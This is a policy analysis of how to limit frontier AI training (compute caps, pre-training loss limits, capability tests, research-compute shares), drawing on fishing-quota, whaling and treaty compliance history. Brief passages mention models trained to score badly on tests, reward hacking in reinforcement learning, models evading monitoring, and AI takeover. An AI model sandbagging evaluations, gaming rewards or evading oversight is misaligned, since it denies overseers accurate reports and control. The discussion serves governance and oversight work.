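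Amodei and Lifland's group would put people inside AI companies rather than take the companies at their word, because more reliable tools do not yet exist. The same people could check a training-compute cap, and adding up chip-hours from a company's records is probably easier than judging whether a model is safe. But these checks work only where the company has to let them in.

### Breaches that the argument does not cover

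Chayes and Chayes's explanations for noncompliance account for honest disputes over counting, late reports and failures by inexperienced regulators. They make an exception for "egregious" violations, such as a company hiding a training run to get ahead of its rivals, which may call for coercion. Their explanations do not always fit ordinary violations either. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution had clear wording and gave its members enough time, and members with more capable governments were no more likely to comply.

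Their own article warns about breaches that nobody can see. A 1954 treaty limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but officials could not easily measure what a captain released in mid-ocean, and stricter limits achieved little. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Shipping authorities could easily check for these, and almost all new tankers complied.

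In a footnote to the article, Chayes and Chayes wrote that members of the whaling convention had "complied fully" with their quotas. It later emerged that the Soviet fleet had falsified its catch reports for decades. Two careful scholars had mistaken concealment for compliance, and AI companies' declarations of their training runs could mislead people in the same way.

The Krasnoyarsk radar was a much easier case than a secret training run would be. The Soviet government could argue about the radar's purpose but could not deny that it existed, whereas a developer could deny that an illegal training run had taken place. The radar also did little immediate damage to American security, so the United States had time for years of argument. A successful secret run might give its owner a lasting advantage within months.

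Partial compliance also achieves less in AI than in pollution control. Most of the benefit of cutting emissions remains when one country in ten refuses, but if one developer in ten breaks a compute cap and trains a system that nobody can control, the others' restraint will only have delayed the disaster. Chayes and Chayes argue that treaties usually survive some defections, but they accept that one serious violation by a major party could cause a treaty to collapse. Only a few companies can train frontier models, so almost any of them would count as a major party.

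The argument is therefore much stronger within one country than between rivals. American regulators could question staff, seize records and fine a company, which raises the chance of detection and the penalty in the earlier deterrence calculation. They could do none of this in China, and reciprocity does not look promising there either. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* describing Amodei's September plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

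### How to tell whether a weak limit worked

A lack of detected breaches would prove little, because weak checks would find few breaches whether companies complied or cheated skilfully. Researchers would need to compare what companies did with what they would have done without the limit. Before the limit took effect, they could forecast the size of the largest training runs, which would grow 16-fold in two years at the recent rate. If independent estimates based on chip deliveries, electricity use and tests of finished models later placed those runs close to the cap instead, this would show that something had slowed their growth.

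If training compute grows more slowly under a limit, the cause might instead be a shortage of chips or money. To rule this out, researchers could look at computing that the limit did not cover, such as serving customers. A shortage should slow both kinds of computing, while an effective limit should slow only training. Researchers could also compare companies under the limit with similar ones outside it, although companies that copy each other's models would blur the difference.

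Slower growth in training compute would still not prove that AI development had slowed, because developers might have found ways to get more from each operation. The most convincing evidence would be that models also began improving more slowly than forecasters had expected when the limit took effect. If training compute appeared to stop growing but models kept improving at the old rate, the cause could be better algorithms or hidden training runs, and only someone with access to the companies' records could tell which.

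## The case that training compute is the wrong thing to limit

A company could stay within a compute cap, report every run honestly and still train a stronger model each year. Better inspection would not help, because training compute only partly determines what a model can do. Most people who make this objection still want a limit, but on something else.

### Getting more from the same compute

Training keeps getting more efficient as researchers design better models, choose better data and waste fewer operations. Common estimates of this algorithmic progress range from a threefold yearly saving in compute, the figure Scher and colleagues cite, to about sixfold. The Institute for Progress gives a much higher figure of at least tenfold.

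Suppose governments set a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and never change it. The table shows how much compute a developer would once have needed to match a run at the cap.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3×10²⁵ | 9×10²⁵ | 2.7×10²⁶ |
| 6× | 6×10²⁵ | 3.6×10²⁶ | 2.2×10²⁷ |
| 10× | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

Even at the slowest rate of improvement in training efficiency, a run capped at 10²⁵ FLOP could achieve in two years what takes 9×10²⁵ FLOP today. At the fastest rate, it could achieve as much as the loosest proposed caps permit today.

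These rates are uncertain because nobody observes them directly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks industry trends, estimates them by comparing how quickly leading models have improved with how much more compute went into them, then using statistics to separate the effect of the extra compute from that of better software. This works only if the compute figures are right, and most companies keep theirs secret.

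On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said that outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's compute and that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms. If outsiders overestimated the training compute of recent models more than that of older ones, they have also attributed to compute some gains that came from better methods.

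Anthropic reported the number itself, and "most" means its largest models may have used more. But the number is less than a tenth of the 10²⁷ that David Sacks associates with leading models, so a cap of 10²⁷ would not have restricted the models McCandlish described. About 29,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ in a hundred days. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, calls this bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train a dangerous model.

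### What counts as one run

McCandlish's figure reportedly includes reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. It then attempts many problems in reinforcement learning, and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Companies began to rely more on reinforcement learning at about the same time, though the timing alone does not prove that this caused the faster growth.

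A cap can cover reinforcement learning, since it uses compute too, but drafters would have to decide which operations to count. Take an invented model with these costs:

| Work | Compute | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8×10²⁴ FLOP | 8×10²⁴ |
| Adjusting weights in reinforcement learning | 1×10²⁴ | 9×10²⁴ |
| Generating the attempts | 3×10²⁴ | 1.2×10²⁵ |
| Using an older model to write training data | 2×10²⁴ | 1.4×10²⁵ |

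Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, the model is legal if only the compute used to change its weights counts, but illegal if the compute used to generate attempts counts too. Generating an attempt is ordinary use of a model, or inference, and Dean and Larsen classify it that way when they divide up a company's compute. An honest company could therefore defend the lower total.

A developer could also stop just below the cap, save the weights and start a "new" run from them. Counting all the compute used over a model's history would close this loophole, but inspectors would then have to trace where each model came from as well as measure its latest run.

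Distillation makes a model's training history harder to trace. A developer trains a new model on a stronger model's outputs, which gives it some of the stronger model's ability for much less compute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the leaders. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference, which also reflects stolen secrets and methods that American companies have already proved. A cap that ignored the stronger model's compute would let one large run improve any number of small models. Counting that compute could put a small company over the cap for learning from today's best models, even if it never owned many chips.

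However a training run is defined, a limit on training compute would not cover the compute a finished model uses. Developers can get better results without further training by letting a model reason for longer before it answers, or by running thousands of copies on a problem.

### A limit on how well models predict

One alternative is to limit a result of training instead of the compute it uses. A pre-trained model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. If it typically gives a probability of one in four to the token that does come next, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. Developers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss, so perplexities of 4 and 2 correspond to losses of about 1.39 and 0.69.

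Du, Zeng and colleagues proposed using loss, instead of model size or training compute, to study when new abilities appear, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, turned a similar idea into a proposal for the industry in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He also published the losses of OpenAI's models going back several years, some of which are listed in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason step by step. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be.

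Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage at length. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone, such as a successor to the present practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* points out that Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a starting date.

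A clear advantage of a loss limit over a compute cap is that better algorithms don't loosen it. If a new algorithm lets a developer reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, a limit of 0.70 is still 0.70. This matters to Pachocki because he thinks AI could help produce a rush of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027.

Pachocki also names four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure, which Mint's *Explained* sets out. Companies test on different texts and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. It misses progress made after pre-training. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and as models approach it, ever smaller reductions in loss will mean larger gains in intelligence, so evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps.

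Comparing different companies' models is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. Models divide text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.0. A model that treats the word as one token scores 1.0 per token, while one that splits it in two scores 0.5. Measuring loss per unit of text instead of per token removes this difference. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft has already reported a loss of 0.819 for one of its models on OpenAI's test text. That comparison was simple because both companies divide text the same way.

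Progress after pre-training is a much more serious problem. As thezvi observes, OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, but their loss hardly changed. Kaplan (2026), replying to Pachocki for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss curve. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models, which uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index.

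| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan found the same pattern in three Claude models, which had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. He also fears that a loss limit would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to maximize its scores or pursue the wrong goals.

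On 2 December the AI Futures Project published a more favourable assessment, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Larsen, Lifland and Westover think the limit would do some good even in its simplest form, but they prefer other ways to slow AI. One of their objections is that companies could cheat. For example, a very capable model that gave zero probability to every token containing the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on normal text. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but subtler ones probably exist. A company might also make the measurement meaningless by accident if it changed its training objective for good reasons.

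Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on pre-training algorithms. They worry that researchers could keep discovering better algorithms during the pause without using them in a large run, and that models could then catch up very quickly if the limit ended or a company broke it. They also worry that spies could steal the unused methods. They suspect that existing pre-trained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

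Kaplan would test finished models on a broad capabilities index, check directly whether they can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research. Tests of finished models count the gains from reinforcement learning, but they come after training, when a dangerous model may already exist. A developer who wants a low score can also train a model to do badly on them.

### A limit on research

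Dean and Larsen would limit the research that produces better models. Under a training-compute cap, a company could use all its chips for experiments, each far below the cap, and apply what it learned to its next legal training run. Limiting the share of chips used for research would slow both the experiments and the training.

Their plan relies on compute disclosures, in which a company regularly reports how it divided its chip-hours among kinds of work. The company would log every job, convert different chips to a common unit and sort the jobs using both AI and human judgement. "Capabilities" compute includes experiments on algorithms and data, the training of stronger models, and internal use of AI to support either. Work that improves both safety and capability counts as capabilities work. In one of their examples, capabilities work falls from about two-thirds of compute to 20%, while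 serving customers rises from 19% to 51%.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration as AI improves itself) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to build something more durable.

Any estimate of the delay has to assume that companies comply and that research slows by a particular amount when it loses chips. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind less than one might expect. The estimate also depends on how fast companies add chips. Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 15% leaves it with less than a quarter of what it had. If the company's total compute doubled every year, research would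 have as much as before in a little over two years, but still less than a quarter of what it would have had without the cap.

Limiting the share of its chips that a company can use for capabilities research also favours large companies. A company with a million chips could put 150,000 into that research, which is more than a rival with 100,000 chips has in total. The limit also depends on a definition that Dean and Larsen admit they cannot make precise. A company could label a capabilities project as safety work or have research done on computers outside its own accounts. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that companies could quickly move the chips back to capabilities research when the limit ended.

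### Why compute still has defenders

Defenders of compute limits can accept most of this and still ask how anyone would check the alternatives. Outsiders can see and count chips, and suppliers can deny them to particular users, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips or rent computing time to a company that has broken the rules, but they cannot withhold an algorithm that everyone already knows. The board concedes that developers might get around some checks by renting data centres in another country.

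The other limits also require some control over compute. A company could obey a loss limit when training on the chips it reports, while training a stronger model on chips it does not report. Dean and Larsen make this point themselves and consider verified disclosures useful for almost any attempt to slow AI.

A cap may also slow algorithmic progress somewhat, because some methods help mainly in large runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which a design that saves about 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP might make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A low cap would deny developers much of that benefit, so estimates of how fast capability could rise under the cap would be too high if they were based on efficiency gains in the largest models. Davidson was studying whether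 better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion, rather than the effects of a cap, and he guesses that scale dependence makes only a small difference to his question.

Governments could also lower the cap as methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1×10²⁴ after two years to hold capability steady. A hundred-day run at the cap would then take about 320 H100s, down from 2,900. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, the cap would have to fall to 10²³, which 29 H100s could reach in a hundred days. Governments would have to agree on how fast methods were improving before setting each new cap, and every reduction would make an illegal run easier to hide.

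| Limit on | What it tracks | What it misses | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Size of a run | Better algorithms, distillation, longer reasoning | Chip numbers and running times, partly visible from outside |
| Pre-training loss | How well a model predicts text | Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning | The model, a shared test text and the training code |
| Tested capability | What a finished model can do | Abilities that the tests do not bring out | Access to models, including unreleased ones |
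| Share of compute for capabilities research | Resources for building stronger models | Growth in total compute, mislabelled projects | Complete job records and enough expertise to classify them |

Measures that track capability more closely require more cooperation from the company. American regulators could compel that cooperation at home, so they have good reason to prefer a limit on research or capability, or a combination of the two, to a fixed compute cap. But compute is the only one of the four measures that the United States or China could even partly estimate in the other country without being given access. That advantage shrinks as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

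Better data could settle some of these questions. If more companies published the training compute of their models, as Anthropic has begun to do, researchers could check whether capability at a given compute is rising threefold or tenfold a year. A falling cap would stay workable for several years at a rate near three, but at a rate near ten it would soon drop below the smallest training runs inspectors could detect. The case for loss limits would be stronger if several companies' models gained similar new abilities at similar losses on a shared test, and weaker if reinforcement learning kept producing large gains from the same pre-trained model. For limits on research, the most useful evidence would come from a company that cut the share of its compute spent on capabilities research and published the results. If its models kept improving at the old rate, either research needs less compute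 than Dean and Larsen think or the company has counted some of its research compute under another heading.

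## Fishing quotas set and exceeded against scientific advice

Fishing quotas are the closest comparison for a compute cap based on expert advice. Scientists recommend how many tonnes can safely be taken from a stock, governments set a quota, and crews report their own catches from places where few people can watch them. Researchers can sometimes estimate the real catch from other evidence, and then work out how much of the overfishing came from governments setting quotas above the scientific advice and how much came from crews exceeding those quotas.

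### Bluefin tuna in 2007

Atlantic bluefin tuna can weigh 400 kilograms and sell for high prices, mostly in Japan. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), whose members are governments, sets the quotas, and a committee of scientists advises it. ICCAT manages two stocks, one in the western Atlantic and a larger one in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean.

For 2007, the committee's advice implied an eastern catch of 15,000 tonnes or less, but the commission adopted a quota of 29,500. According to ICCAT's *Report of the 2008 Atlantic Bluefin Tuna Stock Assessment Session* (2008), the scientists had received only about 15% of members' 2007 catch data on time when they met the following June. They wrote to tell the commission's chairman that they could not judge whether its new recovery plan was working. Members later declared a catch of between 32,000 and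 35,000 tonnes, but the committee estimated the real catch at about 61,000.

| Eastern bluefin, 2007 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Advised limit | 15,000 or less |
| Adopted limit | 29,500 |
| Declared use | 32,000–35,000 |
| Estimated actual use | about 61,000 |

The adopted limit exceeded the advice by 14,500 tonnes (97%), and the estimated catch exceeded the limit by 31,500 tonnes (107%). The catch was therefore about four times the advised level. Members openly declared at most 5,500 tonnes of the catch above the limit, so most of that excess was hidden.

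Perfect inspection would have cut the catch to 29,500 tonnes, still almost twice the advised 15,000. If governments had instead adopted the advised quota and boats had exceeded it by the same 107%, the catch would have been about 31,000 tonnes. Either change alone would have roughly halved the catch, but the second estimate is probably too low, because a lower quota would have given boats more reason to cheat.

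The 61,000 figure is much less certain than the quota because the committee estimated what the fleet could catch, using the number of boats in the Mediterranean and how much each could take. But other evidence also pointed to hidden catches. ICCAT's scientists noticed that exports accounted for nearly all the declared Mediterranean catch, which left almost nothing for Mediterranean countries to eat, although they were thought to eat a lot of the fish.

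Ranching made the catch harder to measure. Boats surround the tuna with large nets and tow them alive to cages, where they fatten for months before sale. Ranches took in 200 tonnes of Mediterranean bluefin in 1997, but 20,000 to 25,000 tonnes a year from 2003. An inspector who weighs a fish at the end has to estimate what it weighed when caught. The scientists had assumed that a caged fish gained 25% in weight in six months, but new samples suggested 14.5%. For every 100 tonnes leaving the cages, the lower figure raised the estimated catch from 80 tonnes to 87.

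Trade documents for 2004 to 2006 suggested that countries were failing to declare 1,000 to 7,000 tonnes a year. The committee believed that the true Mediterranean catch was above 43,000 tonnes when countries were declaring about 24,000, a gap of at least 19,000. Both estimates put the catch above the declared amount, but they differ widely on how far above.

The same commission had far less trouble with the western stock, which relatively few countries fished. Boats there caught 1,624 tonnes in 2007, against a limit of 2,100. This does not prove that they were more honest or better policed, because boats that cannot find enough fish stay under their quota anyway. The catch had been falling for five years, mainly because American boats were landing less.

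For 2009, the commission again set a quota for the eastern stock well above the scientific advice. The scientists recommended between 8,500 and 15,000 tonnes and warned that the fishery might otherwise collapse. The commission chose 22,000 tonnes, 47% above the top of that range (The Independent, 2008). The scientists had also asked for no fishing in May and June, when the tuna spawn, but the commission let industrial boats fish until 20 June. The US government complained in a press release, *United States Pushes for Strong Measures to Protect Bluefin Tuna* (2008), that members had not heeded the science.

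### Estimating the catch from trade records

Fishing crews can misreport their catch, but most bluefin crosses a border, where customs officers record it. Gagern, van den Bergh and Sumaila (2013), in *Trade-Based Estimation of Bluefin Tuna Catches in the Eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean*, used these records to estimate how many tonnes were caught.

They collected import and export figures from 25 countries and grouped them by quarter. Most of the trade was in fillets, so they multiplied the traded weight by 1.45 to estimate the weight of the whole fish. They then subtracted the weight that ranched fish had gained, which they put at 20% in most ranches. So 100 tonnes of traded tuna represents 145 tonnes of whole fish, or about 121 tonnes at capture if all of it came from ranches. They assigned sales in the first half of a year to the previous year's catch, since the fish would have spent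 the winter in cages. They also added estimates for fish eaten in Europe and for recreational fishing.

The paper's preferred estimate was that boats exceeded the quotas by 57% between 2008 and 2011. Its summary gives 44% for 2005–2011, although one passage in the results applies that figure only to 2005–2007.

The result depends mostly on how Gagern and colleagues treated conflicting records. For example, Italy might report sending 100 tonnes to Japan while Japan reports receiving 80. They tried three rules for choosing a figure, each with 81 combinations of their other assumptions.

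| Rule for conflicting records | Catch relative to quota, 2008–2011, all combinations | With their other preferred assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Take the larger figure | 46% to 84% above | 57% above |
| Take the average | 2% to 29% above | about 9% above |
| Use imports only | 11% below to 11% above | about 5% below |

Gagern and colleagues preferred the larger of the exporter's and importer's figures because exporters had a motive to under-report. A country that admitted exceeding its quota would get a smaller one the next year. But this rule also inflates the total by counting some shipments twice. If an exporter records 100 tonnes leaving in March and the importer records them arriving in April, the larger figure is 100 tonnes in both the first and second quarters. Gagern and colleagues acknowledge this bias and grouped the data by quarter rather than by month to reduce it.

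Other errors probably made the estimate too low. Customs records miss tuna sold on the black market or labelled as a cheaper species, such as the 40 tonnes shipped from Italy to Spain as yellowfin in 2012. The estimate also left out countries without a quota, including Panama, through which traders may have moved more than 18,000 tonnes in about a decade.

Gagern and colleagues argue that only a series of doubtful assumptions could reduce the excess to zero, but their own results suggest this is too strong. If the import records are right and Europeans eat as little bluefin as the paper assumes, 26 of the 27 remaining combinations show no excess. So most of the disagreement is about whether to trust the importers' records, which come largely from Japan.

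The commission's scientific committee accepted that boats had greatly exceeded the quota before 2008 but thought that the excess had since become negligible. Its 2012 assessment assumed no illegal catch from 2008 onwards. Pew Charitable Trusts (2012), an American organisation that was campaigning to keep the quota low, objected and publicised a trade study with even higher figures than those of Gagern and colleagues, 62% over quota for 2005–2011 and 77% for 2008–2011. Pew also paid for Gagern and colleagues' 2013 paper, though they state that it had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish. They chose the rule that produced the highest estimate, which suited Pew's campaign, but the funding does not make their numbers wrong.

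Pew reports that the committee asked the commission to set up a working group on trade data and advised leaving the quota near 12,900 tonnes.

By the committee's estimates, the fishery went from catching twice its quota to roughly obeying it within about two years of tighter rules, which would encourage anyone who wants to adopt a limit early and improve the checks later. If Gagern and colleagues were right, much of that improvement was only in the reported figures, but the actual catch had probably still fallen a long way. A 57% overrun on a quota of 12,900 tonnes would be a catch of about 20,000 tonnes, a third of the committee's estimate for 2007, though the two estimates come from different methods. Gagern and colleagues explain that the percentage rose because governments cut the quotas faster than boats cut their catches. A limit can therefore be exceeded by a larger percentage each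 year even while it restrains people more than before.

### Catch documents, observers and smaller quotas

Several things changed at about the same time. ICCAT cut the eastern quota to less than 13,000 tonnes by 2011. A programme it adopted in 2007 required documents to follow each batch of tuna from the boat through the ranch to the final market. This gave importing countries a way to police boats they could not inspect, and Japan alone bought about 80% of the imports. ICCAT also required satellite tracking of vessels and observers on large net boats and at ranches.

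The early catch-document and observer schemes had gaps. Gagern and colleagues cite other researchers who found weak use of the documents and too few observers, and they write that some ranches accepted fish from boats without enough quota. They also found that the estimated excess catch tended to rise and fall with the quota, which may mean that licensed boats took more of it than pirates did. They say their data cannot settle whether this is so. If it is, observers would be a good remedy, because the authorities already know which boats to put them on.

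The commission also deducts overruns from later quotas. A country that catches 1,200 tonnes on a quota of 1,000 may catch 200 fewer in a later year. This works well for an overrun that a country admits, but gives it a reason to hide the next one. If it declares only 1,000 tonnes, it loses nothing unless someone finds out. A one-for-one deduction can therefore deter concealment only if discovery is certain. If the chance of discovery were one in four, the commission would have to deduct more than four tonnes for every hidden tonne to make hiding an overrun worse, on average, than admitting it.

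The stock then grew. The first independent review of the commission, in 2008, had been highly critical. A second, in 2016, found that management had improved, particularly for eastern bluefin, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Independent Review Calls for Improved Management of Atlantic Tunas and Sharks* (2016). By 2017 the scientists thought the eastern quota could rise to 36,000 tonnes by 2020, though they could not confirm that the stock had fully recovered and warned that their model might be overestimating its size. The commission has since raised the quota further, to 40,570 tonnes a year for 2023 to 2025.

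It is difficult to say how much of this the checks achieved, because there is no comparison group without them. Smaller quotas would have helped even if the checks had done nothing. Outside pressure was also rising. In 2010 Monaco proposed a ban on international trade in bluefin, which failed but gave the commission a strong reason to act. Luck with the number of young fish also mattered. In 2008 ICCAT reported that even perfect enforcement gave only about a 50% chance of rebuilding the stock by 2023 if young fish survived at the rate of the 1990s.

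The recovery is still some evidence for the committee's view over that of Gagern and colleagues, because a stock grows more slowly if boats catch 50% more than the quota. But unusually good years for young fish could have hidden the effect of a large illegal catch.

The commission that manages eastern bluefin tuna set the 2017 quota above the scientists' figure, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2017). Better checks had already reduced overfishing by boats, but governments were still tempted to set a generous quota.

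### How false reports distort the next advice

Unreported catch harms a fish stock in the year it is taken, and again when scientists use the false figures to recommend the next quota. Suppose a stock of 100,000 tonnes grows by 20,000 tonnes a year before fishing. With a quota of 10,000 tonnes, scientists expect it to reach 150,000 tonnes in five years. If boats actually take 15,700 tonnes a year, the stock gains only 4,300 a year and needs almost twelve years. Real growth depends on the size and age of the stock, but the same error would make a real recovery plan too optimistic. Gagern and colleagues warned that this was happening with bluefin, because the commission chose its quotas from forecasts that assumed no illegal fishing.

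The false figures can also make advice too strict. If scientists accurately measure the same stock and see it grow by 4,300 tonnes after a declared catch of 10,000, they will conclude that it produces 14,300 tonnes a year, when it really produces 20,000. If they then recommend the largest catch that would keep the stock steady, they will set it 5,700 tonnes too low, and honest crews will have to catch less because others cheated.

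Correcting the error is hard because scientists may not know when the cheating began or how much it changed from year to year. CCSBT, the body that manages southern bluefin tuna, faced this problem after suspicions arose of large unreported catches. It judged the size of the stock partly by the number of fish that boats reported catching for a given amount of effort. In 2007 its scientists wrote that confidence in this measure had "diminished considerably" because of uncertainty about past catches. Years of false reporting therefore also damage the evidence that later scientists need, as Soviet whalers' catch reports did.

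Advisers on a compute cap could make the same kind of mistake, since gains from hidden training runs can look like gains from better algorithms. They would then overestimate algorithmic progress and might lower the cap faster than necessary, which would put honest developers at a further disadvantage.

### Exceeding the advice without breaking a rule

Boats can also exceed a sustainable catch without breaking any rules. The Atlantic tuna commission limited the bigeye tuna catch to 65,000 tonnes from 2016, which its scientists gave a 49% chance of rebuilding the stock by 2028. The 2016 catch was 72,375 tonnes, about 11% over the limit. Pew Charitable Trusts attributes the excess partly to exemptions for countries with small fisheries, and puts the chance of rebuilding at around 38% if catches stayed at that level. Because the agreement allowed these exemptions, inspectors could have confirmed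 every catch without preventing the overrun.

In the European Union, ministers often set fishing quotas above scientific advice. Griffin Carpenter and colleagues compared the two for 2001 to 2015 in *Landing the Blame* (2016). They found that about seven in ten quotas were above the advice and that, on average, quotas exceeded it by 20%. Ministers negotiated behind closed doors, and each could win more fish for the national fleet while the damage to the stock was shared among countries. A 2013 reform required sustainable fishing rates for all stocks by 2020 at the latest, but ministers still set some quotas above the advice after that date.

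These figures compare two published numbers, so they measure the gap between the scientific advice and the quotas well, but they do not show what caused it. Ministers may have given way to lobbying, or judged that a sudden cut would hurt fishing towns more than a gradual one. European governments had inspectors, courts and shared fishing laws, and still set quotas above the advice. This supports the earlier point that verification does little to close the gap.

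Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic is harder to manage because no single body can impose a quota on all the countries that fish it. The United Kingdom, Norway, the European Union, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and others have often agreed on a total in line with the advice and then failed to agree on how to divide it. Each sets its own quota, and these add up to more than the agreed total. If five countries each claimed 30% of the advised catch, their fleets could catch 50% more than advised without any of them exceeding its national quota.

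For 2026, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea advised a mackerel catch of about 174,000 tonnes, 70% less than it had advised for 2025. The United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands then agreed, without the European Union, on a total of about 299,000 tonnes, which was a large cut but still about 71% above the advice. Years of excessive quotas probably contributed to the stock's decline, though poor survival of young fish can also cause one.

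Countries negotiating a compute cap might avoid some of this problem by limiting the size of each training run, because that limit does not have to be divided among them. A limit on total compute would have to be divided, as would a limit on the number of large runs. If the agreed shares added up to more than the safe total, China and the United States could both keep their promises and together exceed that total.

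### Making the advice binding and checking the logbooks

In the United States, the Magnuson–Stevens Act, as amended in 2006, requires regional councils to set annual catch limits no higher than their scientific committees recommend. The councils must also plan in advance how to respond when boats exceed a limit, such as by closing the season early or reducing the next year's catch.

The US fisheries agency, NOAA, reported that in 2023 boats were catching fish too fast from about 6% of the stocks whose status it knew. The law that makes scientific advice binding may not be the only reason this rate is low. American authorities also control most of the waters concerned, spend a lot on science and observers, and can take captains to court. To measure the law's effect, one would have to compare similar fisheries with similar policing, some with binding advice and some without. The law also gives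 a council that wants a higher limit a reason to press its scientists for a higher recommendation.

Australia provides better evidence on how checking affects reports. Its fisheries agency put cameras on boats in several fisheries in 2015. Crews still filled in their own logbooks, but reviewers compared a sample of the footage with what the crews had written. *Changes in Logbook Reporting by Commercial Fishers Following the Implementation of Electronic Monitoring in Australian Commonwealth Fisheries* (Timothy Emery and colleagues, 2019) compared logbooks from before and after the change. Crews reported more discarded fish and more encounters with protected animals once the cameras were running.

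Crews had probably been leaving unwanted animals out of their reports, since boats are unlikely to have begun catching many more just as the cameras arrived. This is closer to causal evidence than anything in the bluefin case, because the agency changed the checking on a known date and researchers could compare the same kind of report before and after. But it was not a randomized experiment, and changes in fishing grounds, wildlife numbers or other rules could explain part of the increase. It also measured the honesty of reports, which can improve even if the harm does not decrease.

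The cameras could have this effect without anyone watching all the footage. If reviewers check one haul in ten at random, a crew that falsifies a single haul has a 90% chance of escaping detection, but a crew that falsifies twenty has only about a 12% chance, because reviewers would have to miss all twenty. Random checks are therefore much better at catching repeated cheating than a single act. A developer could break a compute cap with a single training run, but if that run lasted a hundred days, an inspector who sampled the developer's computing records would have many chances to notice it.

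## Whaling, weapons and pollution limits under weak inspection

The boats that overfished bluefin tuna were mostly private, and their governments at least claimed to be trying to stop them. A government might back a secret training run, so treaties that states themselves broke, or failed to enforce at home, are a closer comparison.

### Soviet whaling

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), a body of governments, has set limits on whaling since the late 1940s under a treaty that the Soviet Union signed in 1946. Whalers had to report the number, species, sex and length of the whales they killed, and where they killed them. Until 1972, no international observers sailed with the fleets to check the reports.

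The Soviet Union began reporting false whale catches in 1948. *Too Much Is Never Enough*, by Ivashchenko and Clapham, compares its reports with the real catch, which researchers have pieced together from secret industry records and interviews with former whalers and scientists.

| Soviet catch | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback whales, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whales, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
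| Sperm whales, Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin whales, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species, Antarctic | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| All species, North Pacific | 169,615 | 194,177 |

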